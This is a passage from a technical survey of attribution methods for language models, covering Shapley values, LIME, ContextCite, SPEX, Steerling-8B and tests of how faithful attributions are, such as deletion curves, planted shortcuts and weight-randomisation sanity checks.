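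Shapley values are also limited, because they give the same scores to two words that can replace each other and two facts that are useful only together. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the output rises only when the second fact is added, so that fact gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each fact scores 0.5, the same as each of the interchangeable words.

### LIME and ContextCite

LIME (2016) also fits a linear function to the outputs for randomly masked prompts, and keeps it sparse so that only a few parts get a score. It gives more weight to masked prompts that are closer to the original. With equal weights on all four versions of the two-word review, each word gets a coefficient of 0.5. With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each version missing one word, and 0.1 for the version with neither word, the coefficient falls to 0.2. As the weight on the version with neither word approaches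 0, the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out score of 0. The user chooses the number of runs.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a similar fit to find which sentences of a supplied context led a model to write a particular statement. Each run draws a random vector $v$ with one entry per sentence, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and deletes the sentences marked 0. The model does not write a new answer. The run only computes the probability $p$ of the original statement, given the shortened context, the question and the answer up to that point. After $m$ such runs, the method solves

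$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} - b - w \cdot v_i \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

and $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$.

The logarithm puts the probabilities on an unbounded scale, which suits a linear function better. On this scale, a drop from 0.99 to 0.9 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45. The penalty on the weights, known as LASSO, sets most of them to zero. That makes sense if a statement depends on only a few sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it usually does. LASSO also makes it possible to estimate the weights with fewer runs than there are sentences.

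In one of their examples, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score a context of 98 sentences. Llama 3 8B had relied on two of those sentences. The outputs fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and removing both lowered the output by about the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. A linear function therefore fits this case well. It would have fitted worse if the two sentences had contained the same information.

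Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs predicted the effect of deleting sentences at least as well as leave-one-out, gradient norms, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When an attacker hid an instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

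These scores identify what caused a statement, which need not be what supports it. A sentence that the model misread can score highest.

All of the methods so far need the probability of the original answer, but some commercial models return only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a network on a model's prompts and answers to judge which sentences go together. They then use it to train a second network that picks out the influential prompt sentences in one pass, without calling the original model. The scores for a new prompt don't come from removing anything from it, so Rezaee and colleagues describe them as observational, not causal.

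### Redundancy and interaction

A common way to measure how much is lost by giving each part of the prompt a single score is to compute $R^2$ over many random masks. It is 1 if the scores predict every masked output, 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average output, and negative if they do worse. For two interchangeable words, the best linear fit to the four versions of the prompt reaches 0.67. The Shapley values reach only 0.33, because they must match the outputs for the empty and full prompts exactly. With three interchangeable words, $R^2$ is 0.43 for the best linear fit and −0.90 for the Shapley values.

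A little repetition is therefore enough to make Shapley values worse than a constant guess at predicting masked outputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that SHAP had a negative $R^2$ in earlier tests on long inputs, and compares its method with LASSO instead. However, Shapley values divide up the output of one full prompt and were not designed to predict the outputs of thousands of masked prompts.

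What the single scores miss is the interaction, which for two parts is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

It is zero if the effects simply add up. It is −1 for the two interchangeable words, which indicates redundancy because together they contribute less than the sum of their separate effects. It is +1 for the two facts that are useless apart.

Groups can be larger than two, and their number grows quickly. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Older methods score every group up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reach about 1,000 inputs by assuming that nearly all groups have no effect of their own. They write the target as a sum over groups,

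$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} F(k),$$

where $m$ lists which inputs are present (1) or masked (0), $k$ lists the members of a group, and $\langle m, k \rangle$ counts the members that are present. This is a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones. For the two interchangeable words, the coefficients are ¾ for the empty group, −¼ for each word and −¼ for the pair. For the two necessary facts they are ¼, −¼, −¼ and +¼. The single-input coefficients are the same in both cases, so apart from the constant, only the pair distinguishes redundancy from joint need.

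SPEX finds the few large coefficients by choosing its masks with an error-correcting code, a scheme engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. It can then identify which groups matter from the pattern of outputs, without searching through all of them. This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately label both "never" and "fails" as positive, whereas SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs up to 20% better than single-input methods. For a question that required three of 128 sentences, its highest-ranked group of three was the one human annotators had marked.

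Kang and colleagues also examined a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences interacted harmfully with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

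ProxySPEX cuts the number of runs about tenfold. It relies on the SPEX finding that when a group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. On two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction method built from many small decision trees, are good at learning functions with this structure. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the accuracy. Across four datasets, its predictions were about 15–25% better than LASSO's, and the gap grew with more runs because LASSO stopped improving. Running time fell by less than the number of runs did, about threefold on a small text model and fivefold on an image-and-text model.

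The table compares the methods on the two small functions.

| Method | Runs for 100 inputs | Two interchangeable words | Two facts, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | About 10³⁰ exactly, or 100 per sampled order | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ContextCite (without logarithm or penalty) | 32–256 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Pair coefficient −¼ | Pair coefficient +¼ |
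| ProxySPEX | About 1,300–5,300 | Pair coefficient −¼ | Pair coefficient +¼ |

For a single long prompt, ContextCite is the practical choice. Its 32 runs take less compute than integrated gradients with 32 steps, because they need no backward passes and each uses a shortened context. The interaction methods give more information, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a list of 200 groups is hard to read. SPEX can also fail if the effects are not concentrated in a few groups.

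### What to put in the gap

So far, "removing" a word has meant setting $x_i$ to 0. For a real prompt, such as "The capital of France is", we need to define more precisely what it means to remove "France".

- Deletion shifts the later tokens and leaves the ungrammatical "The capital of is". Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, leaves more ordinary text.
- A mask token keeps the other tokens in place. BERT and its relatives met this token throughout their training. Llama and most other models that write from left to right did not, so to them it is just an odd string.
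- Padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, also keeps the positions. But models normally see it only at the ends of a text, where the software tells them to ignore it.
- A plausible substitute such as "Italy" keeps the sentence natural. It also brings in information of its own, so "Paris" becomes less likely both because "France" has gone and because "Italy" has arrived.

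ReAGent, a 2024 method for models that generate text, repeatedly replaces a random set of tokens with words that a second language model predicts for those positions, then measures the change in the probability of the original next token. If the probability falls, ReAGent raises the importance scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the others. It stops once the most important tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. Each update requires one run of the model being explained and one of the second model.

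One can also average over every possible substitute. Shilpika and colleagues score token $p_\mu$ of the prompt by

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_{p'_\mu} \Pr(r \mid p')\,\Pr(p'_\mu \mid \text{rest of the prompt})},$$

where $p'$ is the prompt with $p'_\mu$ in place of $p_\mu$. The second probability in the sum also comes from the model, through Bayes' rule. The method leaves nothing for the user to choose, but a full calculation covers the entire vocabulary for each prompt token.

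Because of the weighting, a word's score depends on how predictable the word is from the rest of the prompt. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.9 after "France" and 0.01 after anything else. If the rest of the prompt makes "France" 10% likely, the average is 0.099 and the score is 2.2. If an earlier mention of the Eiffel Tower makes "France" 95% likely, the score is only 0.05, although the model may use the word just as much. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a missing input regardless of the context and inferring it from the inputs that remain. The two approaches agree only if the inputs are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

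### The out-of-distribution objection

Deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" leaves a broken sentence. If "Paris" then becomes less likely, that may be because the prompt no longer identifies the country, or because the model handles broken sentences badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to perturbation methods in general. Zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks lie outside the training distribution, the range of inputs on which the model learned its behaviour. The change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates, which may have little to do with the role of the missing word.

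This objection matters when people read the score as a measure of how the model used a word in the original prompt. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether deleting a suspicious sentence would change the answer, because they can delete it and check, and the result is correct however strange the remaining text is. The problem is more serious for tokens than for sentences, and for methods that mask half the prompt at once than for leave-one-out. LASSO and SPEX use nearly all their runs on such heavily masked prompts, and their high $R^2$ values come from the same kind of prompt.

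### Steerling-8B

An obvious fix is to train the model on inputs with gaps. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Its training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to fill them in. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can attend to its own block and all earlier ones. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs also masked tokens in the user's prompt so that the model would stay used to gaps there.

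Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of token $y$ and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change that the scores imply. Validity means that training included interventions of this kind.

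Masking a word in Steerling meets the validity condition and gives "absent" a clear meaning. Given a masked word, a perfectly trained model of this type would output the average prediction over all the words that could stand there, weighted by their probability. Shilpika and colleagues calculate this average word by word, but here it takes a single run. Training on masked text doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, so a word that the context makes obvious will still score low, and two interchangeable words will still both score 0 under leave-one-out.

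Agreement is less certain for the input scores. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces it, but they compute the score using integrated gradients, with the mask's embedding as the baseline. If only that token changes along the path, the two are equal by completeness. If the whole prompt changes from masks to words together, as is standard, they differ. For the two interchangeable words, the definition gives 0 each and the calculation gives 0.5 each. The published formula is consistent with either path. The path also passes through blends of a mask and a word, which never occurred in training. The four interpretability measures that Guide Labs reports all concern concepts, so none of them tests the input scores.

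Concepts are the other half of the design. A module before the final step splits the model's hidden vector $h$ into three parts, $h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$. Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known concepts, with names that Guide Labs fixed before training, and $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, Madsen and colleagues can split every logit the same way:

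$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Here $W_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$, $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activation and direction of known concept $i$, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of unlabelled concept $j$. Known concept $i$ therefore contributes $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$ to the logit. Setting $k_i$ to zero while keeping the other terms fixed changes the logit by exactly this amount, so agreement holds with ξ = 0.

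The split is exact because of how the residual is defined. A badly trained module would also split the logits exactly, but with most of the weight in ε. An SAE on the same vector would do so too if one kept its reconstruction error. The split's value depends on the size of the residual and on whether the concepts are named accurately. It also covers only the last step, and does not show which prompt tokens activated a concept.

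On held-out text, the concept terms made up 87.6% of the total size of the three terms in the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. These figures include both known and unlabelled concepts, so the share that a reader could interpret by name is smaller by an unknown amount. A language model rated whether each concept's direction favoured words that fit its name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5 before tuning and 3.81 after. Overlap between known and unlabelled concepts, which should be low, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 on Guide Labs' measure.

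Validity also mattered for concepts. Adding a concept's direction to the model's hidden vectors failed to activate about a third of the concepts at any strength before the model had trained on such edits. Guide Labs then compared two short training runs that differed only in whether they included these edits. Including them raised the quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, but barely changed the concept's presence in the text (from 1.21 to 1.24).

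### What it costs

Steerling's base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, average 57.8%, with individual averages from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. These six models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling, so the gap does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

A fairer test compares models trained on the same data with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this at smaller scales and concluded that the module shifts the scaling trend by a small, fixed amount. But the module holds most of the parameters in their smallest models, which distorts the trend. Their largest comparison also used about 250 times less compute than Steerling, so their estimate of how much the module hurts performance at full size is an extrapolation. They also tried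 removing the residual, which sends the whole prediction through concepts, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

Too much masking can also hurt a model's performance. Guide Labs raised the share of masked tokens during pretraining until it centred on 80%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. In a short follow-up run, spreading masking rates evenly between 0 and 100% brought the score back up from 29.8% to 41.6%, while heavy masking lowered it to 28.0%.

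## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested, and how do methods for language models score?

Gradient and perturbation methods often give different scores to the same words, so users must decide which scores to trust. The usual check is to change the prompt and see whether the output changes as the scores imply. The result depends on how much of the prompt the test removes, what it puts in place of the removed text and how it measures the change. On one published test, random scores did better than almost every established method.

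### Faithful or only plausible

An attribution is plausible if it looks right to a person and faithful if it predicts what the model does. Shilpika and colleagues recount that ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, drew this distinction for language models. ERASER measures plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with those that human annotators marked as the reasons for an answer.

A faithful attribution can look implausible to people when a model works differently from a person. Suppose a model rates film reviews by the names of the actors. An attribution that highlights an actor's name would be correct but look like a mistake, and people would find one that wrongly highlights "superb" more convincing. Grading by human judgement would therefore penalise the correct attribution, although exposing such flaws in a model is one of the main reasons to use these methods.

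### Removing the top tokens, or keeping only them

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Two standard tests are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(T_k).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the target when the top tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top tokens are kept, so lower is better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls these two tests disruption and recovery. Some researchers, including Rezaee and colleagues, report how much of the output remains instead of how much it drops, so in their results lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency are better.

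For example, a prompt might have four sentences, A to D, and the probability of the model's original answer might be 0.1, plus 0.5 if A is present, 0.2 if B is present and 0.1 if C is present, with D having no effect. The probability is then 0.9 with the full prompt, 0.4 without A and 0.6 with only A. A method that ranks A first therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.3 at $k = 1$. A method that ranks B first has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.6, which are both worse.

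A deletion curve plots the probability as the sentences are removed one by one, highest score first, so it doesn't require choosing $k$.

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | All removed | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

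A smaller area is better, because the probability falls sooner when the important sentences are removed first. For this prompt, no removal order can give an area below 0.30 or above 0.70. The limits vary by prompt, so areas are only comparable between methods tested on the same prompts and model. An insertion curve instead starts from an empty prompt and adds the highest-scoring parts first.

Deletion curves depend only on the order of the scores. Infidelity also tests their size:

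$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\big(m \cdot a - (f(x) - f(x_m))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $a$ is the list of scores, $m$ marks the parts that a random perturbation removes and $x_m$ is the prompt without them. In the example, scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have an infidelity of zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 give the same deletion curve, but imply that removing B would cost 0.05 when it costs 0.2.

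Redundancy affects these tests as much as it affects the scores. In the review with "superb" and "excellent", comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ is 0 whichever word is ranked first, while sufficiency is perfect because either word alone keeps the output at 1. When two facts are useful only together, comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is poor. A poor result can therefore come from the prompt rather than the method. The tests also run the model on damaged prompts, so the out-of-distribution objection applies to them too.

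### Counting how much of the prompt survives

The 2024 paper that introduced ReAGent also proposed softer versions of the two tests. Both scale each token's score $s_i$ to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros, while soft comprehensiveness does the same with probability $1 - s_i$. Both then measure how much the next-token probabilities change from the original ones and divide by the change that a prompt of zeros would cause.

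Huang and Chan found a flaw in soft sufficiency. The expected number of tokens it keeps is the sum of the scores, so a method with higher average scores leaves more of the prompt intact. They measured the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. One of the methods, value zeroing, sets a token's representation inside the model to zero and measures what changes.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
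|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, which is hard to explain except by the 80 words they kept.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the prompt. Scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 1.4 tokens on average. Setting α = ½ changes them to 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which keep 2.2 tokens on average, without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

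On five datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the correction moved random scores to last place on sufficiency, but none of the eight real methods clearly won. They averaged between 0.459 and 0.505 on one model, against 0.427 for random scores, and between 0.419 and 0.467 on the other, against 0.365. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the prompt. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need the surrounding words or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

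Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest comprehensiveness on both models. However, it beat the runner-up by only 0.520 to 0.517 on one of them, and they had tuned its number of layers on these measures. Random scores beat three established methods on one model and two on the other. When Huang and Chan froze the attention patterns at their values for the original prompt, Grad-ELLM kept its lead on only one model.

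### Planting the answer

The tests described so far have no known right answer to compare an attribution with. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) created one by teaching models to rely on particular words. The researchers invented two tokens, #0 and #1, and inserted them at random places in copies of real texts, such as film reviews. They labelled each copy according to its token, regardless of the rest of the text, and added the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.

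Bastings and colleagues confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut by testing them on new texts containing the tokens. BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Models of the same kinds trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label, so a faithful attribution should rank the planted tokens first.

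Two harder versions use a pair of tokens. In one, #0 and #1 indicate the label only if a third token is also present. In the other, the label depends on which of the two comes first. Precision is the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the shortcut's length. A second measure, depth, is the rank of the lowest-ranked shortcut token. If the tokens of a two-token shortcut rank first and fourth, precision is 0.5 and depth is 4.

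Bastings and colleagues compared gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, each in several configurations. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on BERT. Implementation choices, including which baseline to use and whether to take a norm or a dot product, could change a method's result considerably. Arras and colleagues' test on subjects and verbs also showed that the choice between a norm and a dot product could affect results.

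A planted shortcut gives firm evidence about an easy case, because the model follows a rule that has no exceptions and involves one or two conspicuous tokens. A method that finds those tokens may still fail when an answer depends on many ordinary words. The test also does not check the scores of the other tokens.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) makes the test more realistic by planting actors' names in film reviews and using a large language model as the classifier. It traces the shortcut to early MLP layers, which add information at the name, and later attention heads, which use that information to change the prediction. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, scores tokens through those heads and separated shortcuts from other words better than the older methods did. However, the comparison favours the new method because its design came from studying this same kind of shortcut.

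### Following influence through a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, part of the prompt's influence on the answer is indirect, passing through the written reasoning. Most attribution methods for long outputs score only the prompt's direct influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) adds the indirect influence with a method called CAGE.

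CAGE starts from any existing attribution method and scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, in both the prompt and the response. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they sum to 1 for each generated sentence. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a model writes one intermediate sentence and then an answer. The intermediate sentence depends 0.8 on prompt sentence P and 0.2 on prompt sentence Q. The answer depends 0.1 on P, 0.3 on Q and 0.6 on the intermediate sentence. Q ranks above P on direct scores, 0.3 to 0.1. Adding the influence that passes through the intermediate sentence gives P a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Q a score of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so P ranks above Q. A drawback is that CAGE cannot show that a sentence counted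 against the answer.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods and compared each with its direct version, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They tested on MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, and Facts, where the model has to repeat some of the facts in a list. With two measures based on deletion curves, this made 40 comparisons. The CAGE versions scored better in all of them, by 11% on average. They also scored better in all 40 comparisons on a set of maths problems with four models, by 16% on average.

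The consistency is impressive, but the comparisons are not independent, because both measures come from deleting sentences in the same order. Some margins are also tiny, as in one case where the areas were 0.184 and 0.185, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. The results support adding indirect influence to a method, but they do not establish that the underlying method is sound.

For the maths problems, Walker and Ewetz also had a rough idea of the correct attribution. They inserted copies of "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of each problem and checked whether the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the score. CAGE won 17 of these 20 comparisons. This tests faithfulness less strictly than a planted shortcut does, because it assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need, and used them about equally.

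The two tests also disagreed about which underlying method was best. On the smallest Llama model, with CAGE applied to all five methods, the two based on integrated gradients came first and second at covering the needed sentences, but last and second to last on the deletion curves. Part of the reason may be that the deletion test replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as two of the other three methods do to compute their scores.

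### Integrated gradients against ablation

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) checked integrated gradients against ablation at individual token positions in two small reasoning models, Gemma 4 E4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The models judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, with or without an added remark that the user thought so.

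Im and colleagues scored edits to the model's residual stream, not the prompt's embeddings. They trained a small network to make these edits at each position, halfway through the model, so that the output changed as if someone had added or removed the remark. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each edit contributed to this change. For ablation, they removed one edit, left the others in place and measured the actual loss.

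For each response, Im and colleagues took the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, ranked them by score and by ablation effect, and compared the two rankings. The median Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58 on Gemma and 0.68 on DeepSeek. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. RelP, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, gave 0.18 and 0.16.

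The correlation for integrated gradients was lower when Im and colleagues included every token in a small sample of responses. They suspect that most scores are so close to zero that noise determines their order. The first test is also easier because half of the ten edits chosen for it have unusually large scores. The higher figures therefore show only that integrated gradients can tell strong edits from ordinary ones, not that it can rank every token correctly. The setting also favours the method, because "no edit" is a more natural baseline than any available for a word.

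Many of the highest scores fell on tokens that a reader would not have picked. On Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents scored in the top 5% of their response. Im and colleagues then tested these positions in the original model, without the editing network. They replaced the activations at the closing question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, with those from the other version of the prompt. This reproduced 16% of the remark's effect on Gemma's predictions and 19% on DeepSeek's. Across their tests, the chosen positions had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of equally many random ones, so the highlights were at least partly faithful even though they were implausible.

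### The disagreement problem

Different methods often rank the same tokens differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In a BERT example from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" in a film review had the highest score by gradient norm, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and a middling score by integrated gradients. Someone checking whether the model relied on names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

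Rezaee and colleagues measured agreement between attribution methods on short biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. They counted how often one method's top sentence was among another's top two, allowing for ties. By this measure, leave-one-out and LIME agreed 63% or 76% of the time, depending on which method supplied the top sentence. Raw attention and attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, agreed 76% or 91% of the time. Attention rollout and leave-one-out agreed only about 12% of the time.

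The methods that agreed most use the same kind of information, so they can share a mistake. Saliency and gradient times input both wrongly give "superb" and "excellent" a score of 0, because both methods rely on the same gradient, which is zero for this review. Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. For the same review, leave-one-out gives each word 0 and Shapley values give each 0.5, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word while the other remains, and Shapley values average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added.

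A test can also use the same information as the method it is testing, which Rezaee and colleagues call circular. Leave-one-out, for instance, would have an advantage on any test that measures the drop in the answer's probability. To test methods with access to the model's internals, Rezaee and colleagues have the model write a new answer from the chosen sentences, then ask a separate model whether the new answer still implies the original statement.

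Each method's score was how much of the output survived with only the sentences it chose, minus how much survived without them. The way survival was measured changed which method scored higher. One control only matches the wording of the output to the facts in the prompt, without using the model. It scored 0.725 on Llama when survival was measured by the probability of the original wording, against 0.421 for a version of LIME with access only to the model's text. It scored 0.060 when survival was measured by implied meaning, against 0.131 for LIME. Matching words is a good way to find the source when the task is to restate facts, so a high score on this kind of test does not show that a method has detected anything inside the model.

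### Does any method lead?

No method scores best on all of these tests. In the first four rows of the table, the deletion and insertion scores measure how often the model's answer changes, averaged over three datasets. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from a baseline activation back through the network instead of gradients.

| Test | Model | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Huang and Chan) | Llama 3.1 8B | Value zeroing |
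| Deletion (Huang and Chan) | Mistral 7B | Attention weights |
| Insertion (Huang and Chan) | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepLIFT |
| Insertion (Huang and Chan) | Mistral 7B | Saliency |
| Corrected soft comprehensiveness (Huang and Chan) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Grad-ELLM |
| Corrected soft sufficiency (Huang and Chan) | Llama 3.1 70B | Attention weights |
| Coverage of needed sentences (Walker and Ewetz) | Llama 3 3B | Integrated gradients with CAGE |
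| Deletion on the same maths problems (Walker and Ewetz) | Llama 3 3B | ReAGent with CAGE |
| Implied meaning (Rezaee and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | LIME |

A method's score depends as much on the task as on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, integrated gradients and saliency scored 0.169 and 0.168 on deletion, where higher is better, slightly below the 0.177 for random scores. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, they scored 0.285 and 0.296, well above the 0.229 for random scores. Attention weights were among the best methods on reviews but scored only 0.239 on these questions.

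Shilpika and colleagues report that their probabilistic score was best or close to best in most cases, but they tested only seven prompts on six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. None of the comparisons in the table include AttnLRP.

A result from one model or task is therefore weak evidence about another. Someone who needs to trust an attribution can run a deletion test on their own prompts, removing the same number of tokens for every method and using random scores as a control.

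## When do attributions mislead?

Deletion tests measure a method's average performance. Other researchers have looked for specific ways attributions fail. They change something that should affect the scores and check that the scores change, or change something the model ignores and check that the scores stay the same. Much of this work used image classifiers, where the scores form a heatmap, an image in which each pixel is coloured by its score. Some of the failures also occur in language models, but at least one does not.

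### Randomising the weights

An attribution should explain a particular model, so it should change if random numbers replace the model's learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on several image classifiers, including Inception v3. They randomised the layers one by one from the output and compared each new heatmap with the original. The heatmaps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, stayed almost the same throughout. Adebayo and colleagues compared such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any model.

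With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar when the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), where 0 is black background. A trained network with gradients (2, −1, 1, 3) gives scores of (0, 0, 0.9, 2.4), and a random one with gradients (−3, 2, −2, 1) gives (0, 0, −1.8, 0.8). The scores of the bright pixels differ, but the background scores are 0 in both cases, so the two heatmaps show the same shape.

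*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on a BERT model that classifies film reviews and did not find this failure. The median similarity between integrated gradients before and after randomisation was close to zero. Their explanation is that a token's score is a sum over the entries of its embedding, so positive and negative values cancel, leaving little of the input's own pattern. If that is right, taking a norm instead of a sum would preserve more of the pattern and make the test harder to pass.

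Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the test's results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct heatmap highlights it and a random network's heatmap may do so too. They built tasks in which only part of the image matters. One task joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test on this task.

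Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The test gives high scores to heatmaps that change, and pure noise changes every time, so a noisy method scores well whether or not it explains anything. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, that pixel stays irrelevant whatever happens above, and a faithful heatmap should still show it as irrelevant. The effect is stronger in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. A transformer's residual stream is one such connection, so the objection should also apply to language models.

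Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test and occlusion, the image version of a deletion test, rank attribution methods differently. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on occlusion.

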